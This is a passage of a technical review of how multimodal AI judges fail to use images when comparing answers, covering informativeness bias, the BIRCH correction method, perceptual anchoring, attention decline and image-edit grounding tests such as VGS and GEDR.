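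These are selected examples, and Zou and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Cai and colleagues do give a rate, based on 70 easy questions that their 14 judges answered with 93.2% accuracy on average. The judges rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when the answers came alone, and 77% when a persuasive argument came with them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about 6 points when the wrong answers came with arguments. Knowing the answer therefore makes a judge much less likely to accept a wrong one, but doesn't fully prevent it.

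*MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in eight models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing an assessment. When asked only whether a false claim about an image was true, the models rejected 86.5% of such claims. When a claim they had rejected accompanied a task, they got the task wrong 21.5% of the time. Telling the models to examine the image first reduced this to 14.7%, so they could already see well enough to avoid at least some of the errors.

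### BIRCH: correct the answers, then compare

If a judge can read the image but is distracted by the answers, it may help to make it write down what is true before it compares them. Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, does this with two calls to the same model and no training:

1. The model receives the image, the question and both answers. It revises each answer separately, correcting whatever conflicts with the image and removing claims that the image doesn't support, with a note on what it removed and why.
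2. In the same call, it merges the two revised answers into one text, called the anchor, which should be accurate and as informative as the original answers.
3. In a second call, the model receives the image, the question, the original answers and the anchor, and chooses the answer that is better when compared with the anchor.

For the mug photograph, the model would leave "Three mugs." unchanged. In the longer answer, it would change four to three, keep the ceramic and the wooden table, and remove the steam if none is visible. The anchor might then read "There are three ceramic mugs on the wooden table." The short answer matches this count, and the judge can find the error in the long one by comparing it with the anchor, without counting the mugs again.

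The table shows the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge before and after BIRCH. Accuracies are in per cent and bias is in percentage points.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when people preferred the less informative answer | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
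| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |

Llama-3.2-Vision-90B improved most. Its bias fell by 17.0 points and its accuracy rose by 9.8 points. On VL-RewardBench, the eight judges gained between 2.6 and 5.8 points. But on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, none of the five judges in the table scored above about 50%, the same as guessing.

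The correction step matters more than the extra computation. Zou and colleagues also tried having the judge answer the question without seeing the candidates, then use its own answer as the reference. GPT-4o did better when the less informative answer was right (31.8%) but worse when the more informative one was (80.7%), and its overall accuracy fell to 65.1%. The judge rejected true details because its own short answer didn't mention them. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, marked down an answer suggesting that a car was electric or hybrid, although a charging cable was visible. Having GPT-4o write a caption first didn't help either. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B as the judge, BIRCH took 7.5 seconds per pair, compared with 3.9 for ordinary judging.

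### When the correction is wrong

BIRCH's weak point is that the biased judge also writes the correction, and it can see both answers when it does. If the judge copies "four" from the longer mug answer, the anchor will contain four mugs and the comparison will count against the correct answer. The second prompt describes the anchor as reliable and accurate regardless of its quality.

In one failure that Zou and colleagues document, a chart showed 5,200 million likes for a TikTok user, but the more informative answer gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o wrote 5.2 million into the anchor and then chose that answer because it matched the anchor.

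On average, the anchors improve on the original answers. GPT-5 gave the two original answers mean correctness scores of 3.10 and 3.21, compared with 4.38 for anchors by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 3.74 for anchors by the weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B. BIRCH also raised Gemini's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge by 6.5 points and LLaVA's by only 3.3, as expected if the benefit depends on how well the model reads images. But these averages don't show how many anchors contain a serious error, and GPT-5 may also favour informative text.

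In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), text-only judges that used their own answers as references judged better on questions they had answered correctly and worse on those they had answered wrongly. Zou and colleagues don't break down BIRCH's results this way, so its average gain may hide losses on images that the judge misreads.

A judge may prefer the more detailed answer even when it has a correct anchor. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that text-only judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they believe. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the question was what filled a balloon. The anchor was accurate, but the judge preferred a more informative answer that never named the contents. In the mug example, the longer answer shares more details with the anchor than "Three mugs." does, so a judge that looks for overall similarity could still choose it.

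Cai and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, telling ten judges to answer the question themselves before rating another answer. The judges rejected 13% more wrong answers than when they saw the same persuasive explanations without the instruction. Telling them to decide conservatively raised rejections by 25%, but the effect varied widely between judges. The rejection rate rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B and fell by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

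### A blind judge or a benchmark that text can settle?

Zou and colleagues conclude from the low reliance scores that judges are nearly blind to images, but the scores also depend on the benchmark. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so a rule that always picked that answer would score about 68% without using the image. Even with the image, none of the eight judges scored above 67.6%. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that in such pairs, the answer that fits the image is usually also the more fluent one.

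Question-answering benchmarks can have the same weakness. Lan and Walter found in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) that removing a substantial fraction of the image data given to a model barely lowered its score on a widely used hallucination benchmark.

The benchmark can't be the whole explanation, though. The rule would fail on the remaining 32% of pairs, so a judge that used the image well could gain many points there. GPT-4o got only about a quarter of those pairs right when given the image.

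The average can also hide a larger effect. Zou and colleagues report that the image helps more when the less informative answer is right, and that the bias is larger without the image. These are the same finding, since the difference in reliance between the two groups equals the change in bias:

$$\text{IRS}_{-} - \text{IRS}_{+} = \text{IB}_{\text{without image}} - \text{IB}_{\text{with image}}$$

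The largest reported change was 18.6 points. A judge with that change might gain only one point overall on MLLM-as-a-Judge from seeing the image. If so, the image would have raised its accuracy by about 14 points in the group where the less informative answer is right and lowered it by about 5 points in the other group. Such a judge is responding to the image, even though its reliance score is close to zero.

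Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, observed this kind of cancellation directly. They had 13 MLLMs label whether a phrase in a sentence was figurative or literal. Adding a picture of the correct meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, but agreement with human annotators fell only from 54.4% to 53.7%. Similar accuracy with and without an image therefore doesn't mean similar verdicts, though the changes don't show that the models used the pictures well, because the pictures were irrelevant to the task.

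### Newer judges

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models, some of them newer, on questions written so that a judge would need the image. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, first with the image and then with a black picture in its place. If $y$ is the first score and $\hat{y}$ the second, the measure is the average share of the possible drop that the judge made:

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(0,\,y-\hat{y})}{y-1}\;\middle|\;y>1\right]$$

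A judge that lowered a score from 9 to 5 would get 0.5 for that answer. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.91, Claude Opus 4.5 0.68 and GPT-5.1 only 0.19. The mean across all models and settings was 0.29. Progress has therefore been uneven, and GPT-5.1 still gives high scores to answers it could not check. A large drop shows that a judge responded to the missing image, but not that it would have counted the mugs correctly if it had seen the image.

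The judges that Cai and colleagues tested do use their images. When the researchers gave 11 of them blank images instead, the judges got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation. With the real images, plausible explanations mainly made the judges more willing to accept any answer. They accepted more wrong answers but also rejected fewer correct ones (12.6% with plain justifications, down from 23.3%), so overall accuracy dropped by less than two points. In a comparison like the mug example, where only one answer comes with supporting detail, this willingness would favour that answer.

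Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, largely resisted the explanations. When wrong answers came with plain justifications, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. GPT-5.4's fell from 35.4% to 27.1%. These percentages come from only 96 wrong answers, and explanations did sway GPT-5.6 Luna on a second set of questions, which asked about objects in photographs.

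## Does the judge fail to see the image, or fail to use what it sees?

Zou and colleagues gave a few examples of judges that described an image correctly when asked about it but then preferred an answer that contradicted it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. On questions from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, they paired correct answers with versions that contained a visual error but kept the original line of reasoning, and had judges compare the two. Let $y_c$ be the correct answer, $y_v$ the version with the visual error and $s$ the judge's score. The judge makes an error whenever

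$$s(x,y_v) \ge s(x,y_c)$$

so giving both answers the same score also counts as an error. Park and colleagues call the tendency to make such errors perceptual judgment bias.

### Misreading the image or following the answer

A judge might prefer the wrong answer because it misreads the image, or because it follows the answer's description even though it can read the image correctly when asked. Park and colleagues call the second error response anchoring. To tell the two apart, they ask the judge the visual question directly. Suppose an image shows three mugs, but the judge prefers an answer that describes four to one that describes three. They classify the error as misreading if the judge also answers "four" when asked how many mugs there are, and as anchoring if it answers "three".

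The table gives the errors as percentages of all comparisons.

| Judge | Misreading | Anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

Flex-Judge-VL-7B was trained to judge using only written reasoning, without images, yet it made fewer errors of both kinds than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge further to produce Perception-Judge-Flex-7B. Anchoring accounts for more than half of the errors in every row, so a judge that never misread an image could still make many of these errors.

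The direct question is an imperfect test. A judge can guess the right number, so an error that looks like anchoring may really be a misreading. It can also fail a question because it reasons badly about something it read correctly. The percentages also include comparisons in which the judge couldn't answer the direct question, so they don't measure how often it ignores what it can see. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 80% of the direct questions correctly, anchoring would affect 20.5% of the comparisons in which it did so, rather than 16.4% of all comparisons.

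### Why judges miss purely visual errors

Park and colleagues also made a third version of each answer, with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. The two untrained judges told these answers from the correct ones with more than 80% accuracy. When the wrong answer contained only a visual error, their accuracy fell by more than 10%.

For the mug photograph, an answer with both errors might read, "There is a blue mug, a white one, a green one and a red one, which makes five." A judge can reject it without the photograph, because the answer lists four mugs and counts five. If the answer says "which makes four", the text is consistent, and only the photograph shows that there is no red mug. Many bad answers contain both kinds of error, so a judge can do well on them by reading the text carefully.

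### Training a judge to rank visual errors

To train judges on this distinction, Park and colleagues built the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset (PPJD). They started from MMPR, an existing collection of multimodal preference pairs, and prepared each example in four steps:

1. A strong model such as GPT-5 checks the preferred answer against the known solution, and the developers discard the example if the two don't match.
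2. The model lists three to six visual details that matter for the question but don't appear in its wording, such as counts, colours or positions.
3. A model rewrites the correct answer with one or more of these details changed, keeping its format and line of reasoning.
4. It writes another version that changes visual details and also adds a reasoning error.

The developers discard the two rewritten answers unless both end in a wrong final answer. The finished dataset has about 3,000 examples, 45% of which are general questions about images, including counting.

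The judge scores all three answers, and the scores determine a ranking $\hat\pi$. The target ranking $\pi^*$ puts the correct answer first, the one with only a visual error second and the one with both errors last. The reward is

$$R = F\left(1-\frac{d(\hat\pi,\pi^*)}{3}\right)$$

where $F$ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the distance between the two rankings. The possible rewards for a correctly formatted output are:

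| Judge's ranking, best to worst | Reward |
|---|---|
| correct, visual error, both errors | 1 |
| correct, both errors, visual error | 2/3 |
| visual error, correct, both errors | 2/3 |
| visual error, both errors, correct | 1/3 |
| both errors, correct, visual error | 1/3 |
| both errors, visual error, correct | 0 |

Park and colleagues say a weighted edit distance inspired $d$. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. An ordinary edit distance would be 2 for all five wrong rankings, so each would earn 1/3. The rewards in the table instead match a $d$ that counts the pairs in the wrong order.

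Only one of the three pairs, the correct answer against the one with a visual error, clearly requires the image. A judge that used only the text could put the doubly wrong answer last and guess the order of the other two. Half the time it would earn a reward of 1, and otherwise 2/3, for an average of 0.83. GRPO can still correct this judge, as long as the five rankings sampled for an example don't all contain the same mistake.

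### Did the training make the judge look?

After this training, Flex-Judge's error rate on purely visual errors fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Anchoring fell by nearly half and misreading by just over a quarter, which is what we would expect if the training mainly taught the judge to use details it could already read.

The gains on the ordinary MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark were smaller. This benchmark measures how closely a judge agrees with humans when it scores a single answer, compares two answers or ranks several. The table gives the mean correlation with human scores over 14 tasks, the accuracy on pairs without ties, and the edit distance from human rankings, where lower is better.

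| Judge | Single scores | Pairs (%) | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 0.30 | 62.3 | 0.517 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 0.35 | 64.5 | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.36 | 66.3 | 0.498 |
| Perception-Judge-Qwen3-4B | 0.38 | 69.1 | 0.444 |
| GPT-4V | 0.42 | 71.7 | 0.361 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 73.6 | – |

Park and colleagues conclude that their two trained judges match leading proprietary models at scoring single answers, but both judges score below GPT-4o when each model's correlations are averaged over the 14 tasks. They report average correlations of 0.466 and 0.457 for the judges and 0.439 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o's figure is the mean of its 14 task results.

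Most of the benchmark gain also seems to come from ordinary preference training. When Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 ordinary MMPR examples, its accuracy on pairs rose from 62.3% to 64.1%. Training on the same number of PPJD examples raised it to 64.4% with a reward for each pair and to 64.8% with the ranking reward. They made this comparison only on the benchmark, so the planted errors may still explain why the judge got better at catching purely visual errors.

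Planted errors also differ from the errors that models make on their own. Every wrong answer in PPJD reaches a wrong conclusion, so the judge is never trained on an answer that gives the right count but invents a detail, such as steam rising from a mug. A judge with informativeness bias tends to reward such details. A model lists the visual details for the dataset, so the dataset also leaves out anything too fine for that model to detect.

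A model rewrote all the wrong answers but not the correct ones, so the rewriting may have left traces in the wording that a judge could learn to recognise, as with POVID. The test errors resemble the training errors, so a judge that relied on such traces could improve on both the training data and the test.

### Does attention to the image fade?

Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar gap by editing the image instead of the answer. On their two main datasets, the typical judge changed its verdict to match only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. They note that researchers disagree about whether this happens because the model pays less attention to the image as it writes, resolves conflicts between image and text in favour of the text, or repeats its earlier reasoning instead of looking at the image again.

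Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions, not judging answers. Cai and colleagues' experiment with plausible explanations manipulated the text that judges read, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model when a verdict changes.

The attention account starts from how these models generate text. For each new token (a word or part of one), the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens, including those that represent the image. The weights add up to one. If $V$ is the set of image tokens, $T$ the set of text tokens and $z_j$ the raw score of token $j$, the image's share of the attention is

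$$\frac{\sum_{j\in V} e^{z_j}}{\sum_{j\in V} e^{z_j}+\sum_{j\in T} e^{z_j}}$$

*Look on Demand* (2026) explains that the image's share of attention tends to shrink as the text grows, because the number of image tokens stays fixed. If all tokens had equal scores, which they don't in real models, 1,000 image tokens would get 80% of the attention alongside 250 text tokens, but only 50% alongside 1,000 text tokens.

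Measurements mostly fit this account. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens on all four benchmarks and then declined, while attention to the generated text kept rising. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar decline. But the smaller models in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) attended to the image intermittently while reasoning and then sharply when they wrote the answer. *MJ1* (2026), a judge that describes the images before comparing answers, was designed to counter the decline in attention to the image.

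These studies measure attention without changing it, so they can't show that the decline causes errors. A model may attend less to the image because it has already extracted what it needs. *Don't Blink* (2026) argues that a model can write a fluent, confident answer after it has stopped attending to a diagram, and that whether this matters depends on the task.

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the image partway through an answer to test whether accuracy depended on it. In their main test, Qwen2.5-VL-32B first identified the part of a picture that contained a certain object, then worked out how many objects of a given colour were in that part. Blocking the image before the model had written down the colours lowered its accuracy. Blocking it afterwards caused no measurable loss overall.

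They also replaced the stored image information with that of a picture with a different count. This moved the model's answers towards the new count if they did it before the model had written the colours, but not afterwards. Blocking the image no longer mattered when the prompt supplied the colours, but it still did when the prompt contained equally long text without them.

Earlier access to the image matters as well as the written text. In another test, Osaka and colleagues had the model continue from the same 64 tokens of text, with or without access to the image while it processed the question. Blocking the image after those tokens lowered accuracy by 6 points if the model had that earlier access and by 14 points if it didn't.

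Low attention to the image late in an answer can therefore be harmless if the text already contains the relevant facts. The risk is greater for a judge, because the answers it compares already describe the image before it writes anything. If it accepts an answer's mention of "four mugs" as fact, it may stop relying on the photograph too early. Osaka and colleagues supplied accurate descriptions, so they didn't test what happens when the text is false.

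### Does text win when it conflicts with the image?

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested whether a model that calls a blue banana yellow has failed to register the blue. They showed ten models pictures of objects in unusual colours and trained simple classifiers to identify the colour shown from each model's internal states. The classifiers worked well from the first tenth of the network onwards, and almost equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models register the colour but the expected colour outweighs it, which they call arbitration failure.

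This evidence is correlational. A classifier can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that models succeeded more often when the image's colour had a larger lead over the expected colour in the final layer, with a correlation of 0.85 across seven models. But that lead is close to the answer itself, so it doesn't explain why the model chose one colour over the other.

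They then copied internal states from a run with a normal yellow banana into a run with the blue one. This changed between 60% and 84% of the answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. In most of the models, copying only the states of the image tokens had nearly the same effect. The experiment shows that the image information at that layer affects the answer, but not how an expectation overrides a conflicting image, because after the copying both the image information and the expectation favour yellow.

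A further experiment strengthened the signal that distinguishes the recoloured pictures from normal ones. With the best layer chosen for each model, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models. These small gains suggest that the strength of the image signal matters somewhat even when a classifier can already detect the colour.

In these conflicts, the models usually followed the image. They did so in 58% to 96% of the colour examples, depending on the model. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found that models can follow the image even when they shouldn't. They showed five models a blue strawberry, for example, and asked what colour strawberries usually are. The models answered only 17.7% to 55.7% of such questions correctly, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

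Lietzow and colleagues then switched off 2.5% to 4.8% of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Where the models had correctly given an object's usual colour, 68% to 96% of their answers changed to the colour in the picture. At most 7.5% of answers about the picture itself changed. So in these models, the colour in the picture was the default, and a small set of heads supplied the usual colour. The study covered only examples that the models had answered correctly, so its results don't explain why a model wrongly calls a blue banana yellow.

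A judge also often faces a false statement in an answer, which is different from an expectation learned in training. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) tested models on images with contradictory captions, such as a dog labelled as a cat. Some models favoured the image and others the caption.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the mug example. The researchers selected images in which a model had counted the objects correctly, then asked it to describe a larger number of them, such as four waterlilies when there were three. The three models tested went along with the false number in 43% to 64% of cases. Switching off three to ten attention heads reduced that rate to 1% to 10%, and the models then gave the true count in 71% to 78% of cases. Switching off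 the same number of random heads in the same layers had little effect. With the selected heads off, the models still counted about as well as before when asked directly, and one improved by four points.

This experiment intervenes on the supposed cause by disabling the components that copy the false number, and the error largely disappears. However, a request to describe four waterlilies presupposes the number, while a judge is instructed to assess the answers.

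The same results also make it harder to separate misreading from anchoring. The models usually resisted the false number when there were two to four objects, but followed it in up to 80% to 90% of cases when there were more than four. They had counted all of these objects correctly when asked directly, but were less confident when there were more. Some errors that Park and colleagues classify as anchoring may therefore come from a weak reading of the image that was just good enough to answer the direct question.

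### Does the model repeat its earlier reasoning?

Models that reason at length often write that they will check the image again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers replaced that image with a similar one with a different correct answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. In a variant, the instruction to check came from the user in a new turn.

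The table gives accuracies on the new image in per cent. "Thinking" versions write longer reasoning than "Instruct" versions.

| Model | No earlier reasoning | Model's own remark | User's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

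The larger Thinking model lost nearly 55 points after its own remark but recovered most of them after the user's instruction, even though the same earlier reasoning was still in place. It could therefore read the new image but mostly didn't use it without the instruction. Shi and colleagues call this reasoning inertia.

They also varied how much of the earlier reasoning the model kept, and accuracy fell steadily as it kept more. This doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer excerpt is also more likely to contain the old conclusion.

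A user's instruction generally raised attention to the image more than the model's own remark did, but this alone is only a correlation. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image tokens after the model's remark, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 46.6% to 54.5% in the Instruct version and from 36.6% to 54.8% in the Thinking version. Low attention to the image is therefore one cause of the failure, but the Thinking version remained 21 points below its accuracy without the earlier reasoning.

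The image doesn't change while a judge works, so this exact situation wouldn't arise. But a judge that copies "four mugs" from an answer early in its assessment also has a false statement in its own text, and it may not correct the count even if it later writes about checking the photograph.

But inertia can't explain every failure to use the image. In the blue-banana test, the models chose the wrong colour before writing any reasoning, so they had no earlier reasoning to repeat and no long text to draw attention away from the image. Making a judge write less might reduce inertia, but it wouldn't remove conflicts between the image and what the model expects or has just read.

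## How can one test whether a verdict depends on the image?

One can change the image, keep the text the same and see whether the verdict changes. The simplest tests replace the image with a blank one or with one from another question. Neither test needs human labels, but the verdict can change in both even if the judge doesn't use the detail that determines which answer is right.

### Blank and swapped images

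Khanbayov and Kurban ran both tests on nine judges. Each judge scored one text at a time, and a threshold turned the score into a verdict of accept or reject. The four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts on average when given a blank image and 57% when given a wrong one. Four open-weight general-purpose models showed the opposite pattern, changing 24% for a blank image and 41% for a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest gap, changing 90% for a blank image and 33% for a wrong one. A judge that reacts much more to a blank image than to a wrong one may be responding mainly to whether it has an image at all.

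Replacing the image with a wrong one doesn't always call for a new verdict. If a text claims that there are four mugs and the photograph shows three, a grounded judge rejects the text. It should still reject the text when given a photograph of an empty street instead. Even a perfect judge would therefore change fewer than 100% of its verdicts, and the right percentage depends on how many of the texts were true to begin with.

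A judge can also change its verdict without using what the image shows. In Omar and colleagues' experiment on figurative phrases, the prompt told the judges to ignore the picture, yet a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4% of labels, about as many as a picture of the correct meaning. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went in the direction of the meaning shown.

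An unchanged verdict is ambiguous too. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ill-Posed by Design* that when several cues support the same answer, removing one may not change it. For example, if an auditor covered the handles of the mugs, a judge could still count the mugs by their rims.

A judge that needs the image may still not use the relevant part of it. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of several computer-vision outputs, such as depth maps or edited photographs, was best on a named criterion. With blank or swapped images, the accuracy of six judges fell to between 26.9% and 33.0%, about the 32.2% expected from guessing. But when Vu and colleagues removed the criterion and asked which output was better overall, the judges kept 86% to 97% of their original accuracy. The output that is best on one criterion may often be the best overall, so the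 judges may have used the criterion when it was given, but their accuracy can't show that they did.

### Nine kinds of change in MM-JudgeBias

*MM-JudgeBias*, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, extends the simple tests to nine kinds of change, each meant to reveal a different bias. Its 1,804 samples come from 29 existing benchmarks. As in the black-picture test, a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 before and after the change.

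Five of the changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so its score should fall. The measure is the same as in that test, the share of the possible drop that the judge made, which Lee and colleagues call Bias-Deviation (BD). The other four changes shouldn't affect the score. For these, the measure is Bias-Conformity (BC):

$$\text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}\right]$$

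Here $y$ is the score before the change and $\hat y$ the score after it. The denominator is the largest change possible from $y$. If a score moves from 7 to 5, it has moved two of a possible six points, and the BC is 0.67. The table gives averages over all models and settings. Higher is better for both measures.

| Change | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Black picture instead of the image | BD | 0.29 |
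| Question removed | BD | 0.32 |
| Question removed and image blackened | BD | 0.55 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.98 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.52 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | BC | 0.86 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | BC | 0.91 |
| Image altered without changing its meaning | BC | 0.84 |
| Words from the question written on the image | BC | 0.87 |

The judges almost always noticed an unrelated question, which they could do by comparing it with the answer. They reacted only about half as strongly to an unrelated image.

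Neither measure is enough by itself. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have a perfect BC of 1 and a BD of 0. Its average over the nine changes would be 0.44, not far below the 0.54 of Prometheus-Vision-7B, a model trained to judge. LLaVA-Critic-72B, another trained judge, had a BC between 0.93 and 0.97 under harmless changes, but a BD of only 0.15 for a black picture and 0.25 for an unrelated one.

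Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more to an unrelated image (0.91) than to a black one (0.56), the reverse of what Khanbayov and Kurban found. In *MJ1*, too, a wrong image disrupted verdicts more than a blank one. The studies used different questions and measures. BD measures how far a score falls, while Khanbayov and Kurban count verdicts that cross a threshold in either direction. Which image a judge reacts to more may therefore depend on the test as well as the judge.

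A judge shown a black picture may also have no sensible score to give. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges and allowed them to decline, which they did in 6.5% to 26.1% of cases. The overall averages barely changed, but BD for missing inputs fell from 0.38 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The calculation excludes cases where a judge declined, even though declining is a good response to a missing image.

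### Editing the image so that the truth changes

In Khanbayov and Kurban's main test, an auditor changes one relevant detail of the image and leaves the rest intact. Suppose a text claims that a photograph of three mugs shows four. The auditor adds a fourth mug to the photograph, which makes the text true. A grounded judge should reject the text with the original photograph and accept it with the edited one.

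Some verdicts might change after any alteration, so the auditor also saves the original image again in a way that preserves its content and counts how many verdicts change. Let $X$ be the original image, $\tilde X$ the edited one, $X^+$ the re-encoded one, $T_v$ the text with the visual error and $v$ the judge's verdict. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

$$\text{VGS} = \underbrace{\Pr\big[v(\tilde X,T_v)\neq v(X,T_v)\big]}_{\Delta_{\text{flip}}} - \underbrace{\Pr\big[v(X^+,T_v)\neq v(X,T_v)\big]}_{\Delta_{\text{null}}}$$

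A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always gives the right verdict scores 1. If a judge changes 50 of 100 verdicts after the edits and 5 after the re-encoding, its score is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) shows how much subtracting the control rate can matter. Models predicted how persuasive an image was and explained why. Editing the evidence they cited changed 66.7% of the predictions, but random edits changed 46.1%, and visible edits designed not to affect persuasiveness changed 49.1%. Without these controls, the 66.7% would have looked like much stronger evidence that the models used what they cited.

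Re-encoding an image is a milder control than visibly editing it. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, re-encoding changed 3.8% of verdicts, while edits that reversed the truth changed 41.0%. A judge might still have reacted to traces left by the editing tool. To check this, Khanbayov and Kurban used the same tool on an irrelevant part of the image and recalculated the scores of eight judges. The scores changed by 0.025 on average, so such traces explain little of the effect.

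### Checking the judge on the original image

A judge can have a low VGS because it ignores the image or because it misses the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore add a test that needs no edited image. The judge sees the original photograph and scores two texts that are identical except for one detail. The correct text, $T$, gives three mugs, and $T_v$ gives four. The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) is the share of items on which the correct text gets the higher score, $s$:

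$$\text{GEDR} = \Pr\big[s(X,T) > s(X,T_v)\big]$$

This test resembles the one by Park and colleagues described earlier, which also counted a tied score as a failure. If the wording doesn't indicate which text is better, a judge that ignores the image should prefer each text equally often. Its GEDR is 0.5 minus half the rate of ties, so it can't exceed 0.5 except by chance. A GEDR reliably above 0.5 shows that the judge is using the image.

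### How a low grounding score can be a false alarm

The two tests together give an estimate of how much worse the judge reads the edited images than the originals. The calculation rests on valid edits and three further assumptions:

- The verdict depends on the image only through the judge's reading of one detail, here the number of mugs, and whether that reading matches the text. Any randomness in the judge stays the same from one image to the next.
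- The correct and false texts are equally plausible without the image, and the judge scores both by the same rule.
- When the judge misreads the original image, it never arrives at exactly the false value in the text. It may count two mugs instead of three, but not four.

"Reading" here means the value the verdict is based on. If a judge registers the fourth mug internally but an expectation overrides it, its reading is the same as that of a judge that never registers the mug. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on why edits fail. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that models correctly counted the legs of animals with an added leg only about 2% of the time, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that models often register an unusual colour even when they don't report it.

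Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, and $\pi_2$ the share of edited ones. The calculation then has four steps:

1. On the original photograph, the judge scores "three" above "four" exactly when it reads three, so GEDR equals $\pi_1$.
2. It never reads four in the original, so it starts by rejecting the text with four mugs. Its verdict changes after the edit only if it reads four in the edited photograph, so $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ equals $\pi_2$.
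3. Subtracting the re-encoding rate gives $\text{VGS}=\pi_2-\Delta_{\text{null}}$.
4. Subtracting this from GEDR and rearranging gives the edit-miss rate:

$$\pi_1-\pi_2 = \text{GEDR}-\text{VGS}-\Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Suppose a judge reads 80 of 100 original photographs correctly and 50 of the edited ones, and the re-encoding changes five verdicts. Its GEDR is 0.80, its VGS is 0.45, and its edit-miss rate is 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.30. An auditor who saw only the VGS would underestimate how well the judge reads the photographs it will encounter in use.

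The edit-miss rate is a net difference, despite its name. A judge that read half of the photographs correctly only before the edit and the other half correctly only after it would have a rate of zero, even though it missed half of the edits.

The result also predicts that VGS won't exceed GEDR unless editing makes the detail easier to read. If a judge has a low VGS but a higher GEDR than it could reach without the image, the low VGS is therefore a false alarm, and it might lead the auditor to discard a judge that does use the image.

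### A judge with scores of 1.00 and 0.00

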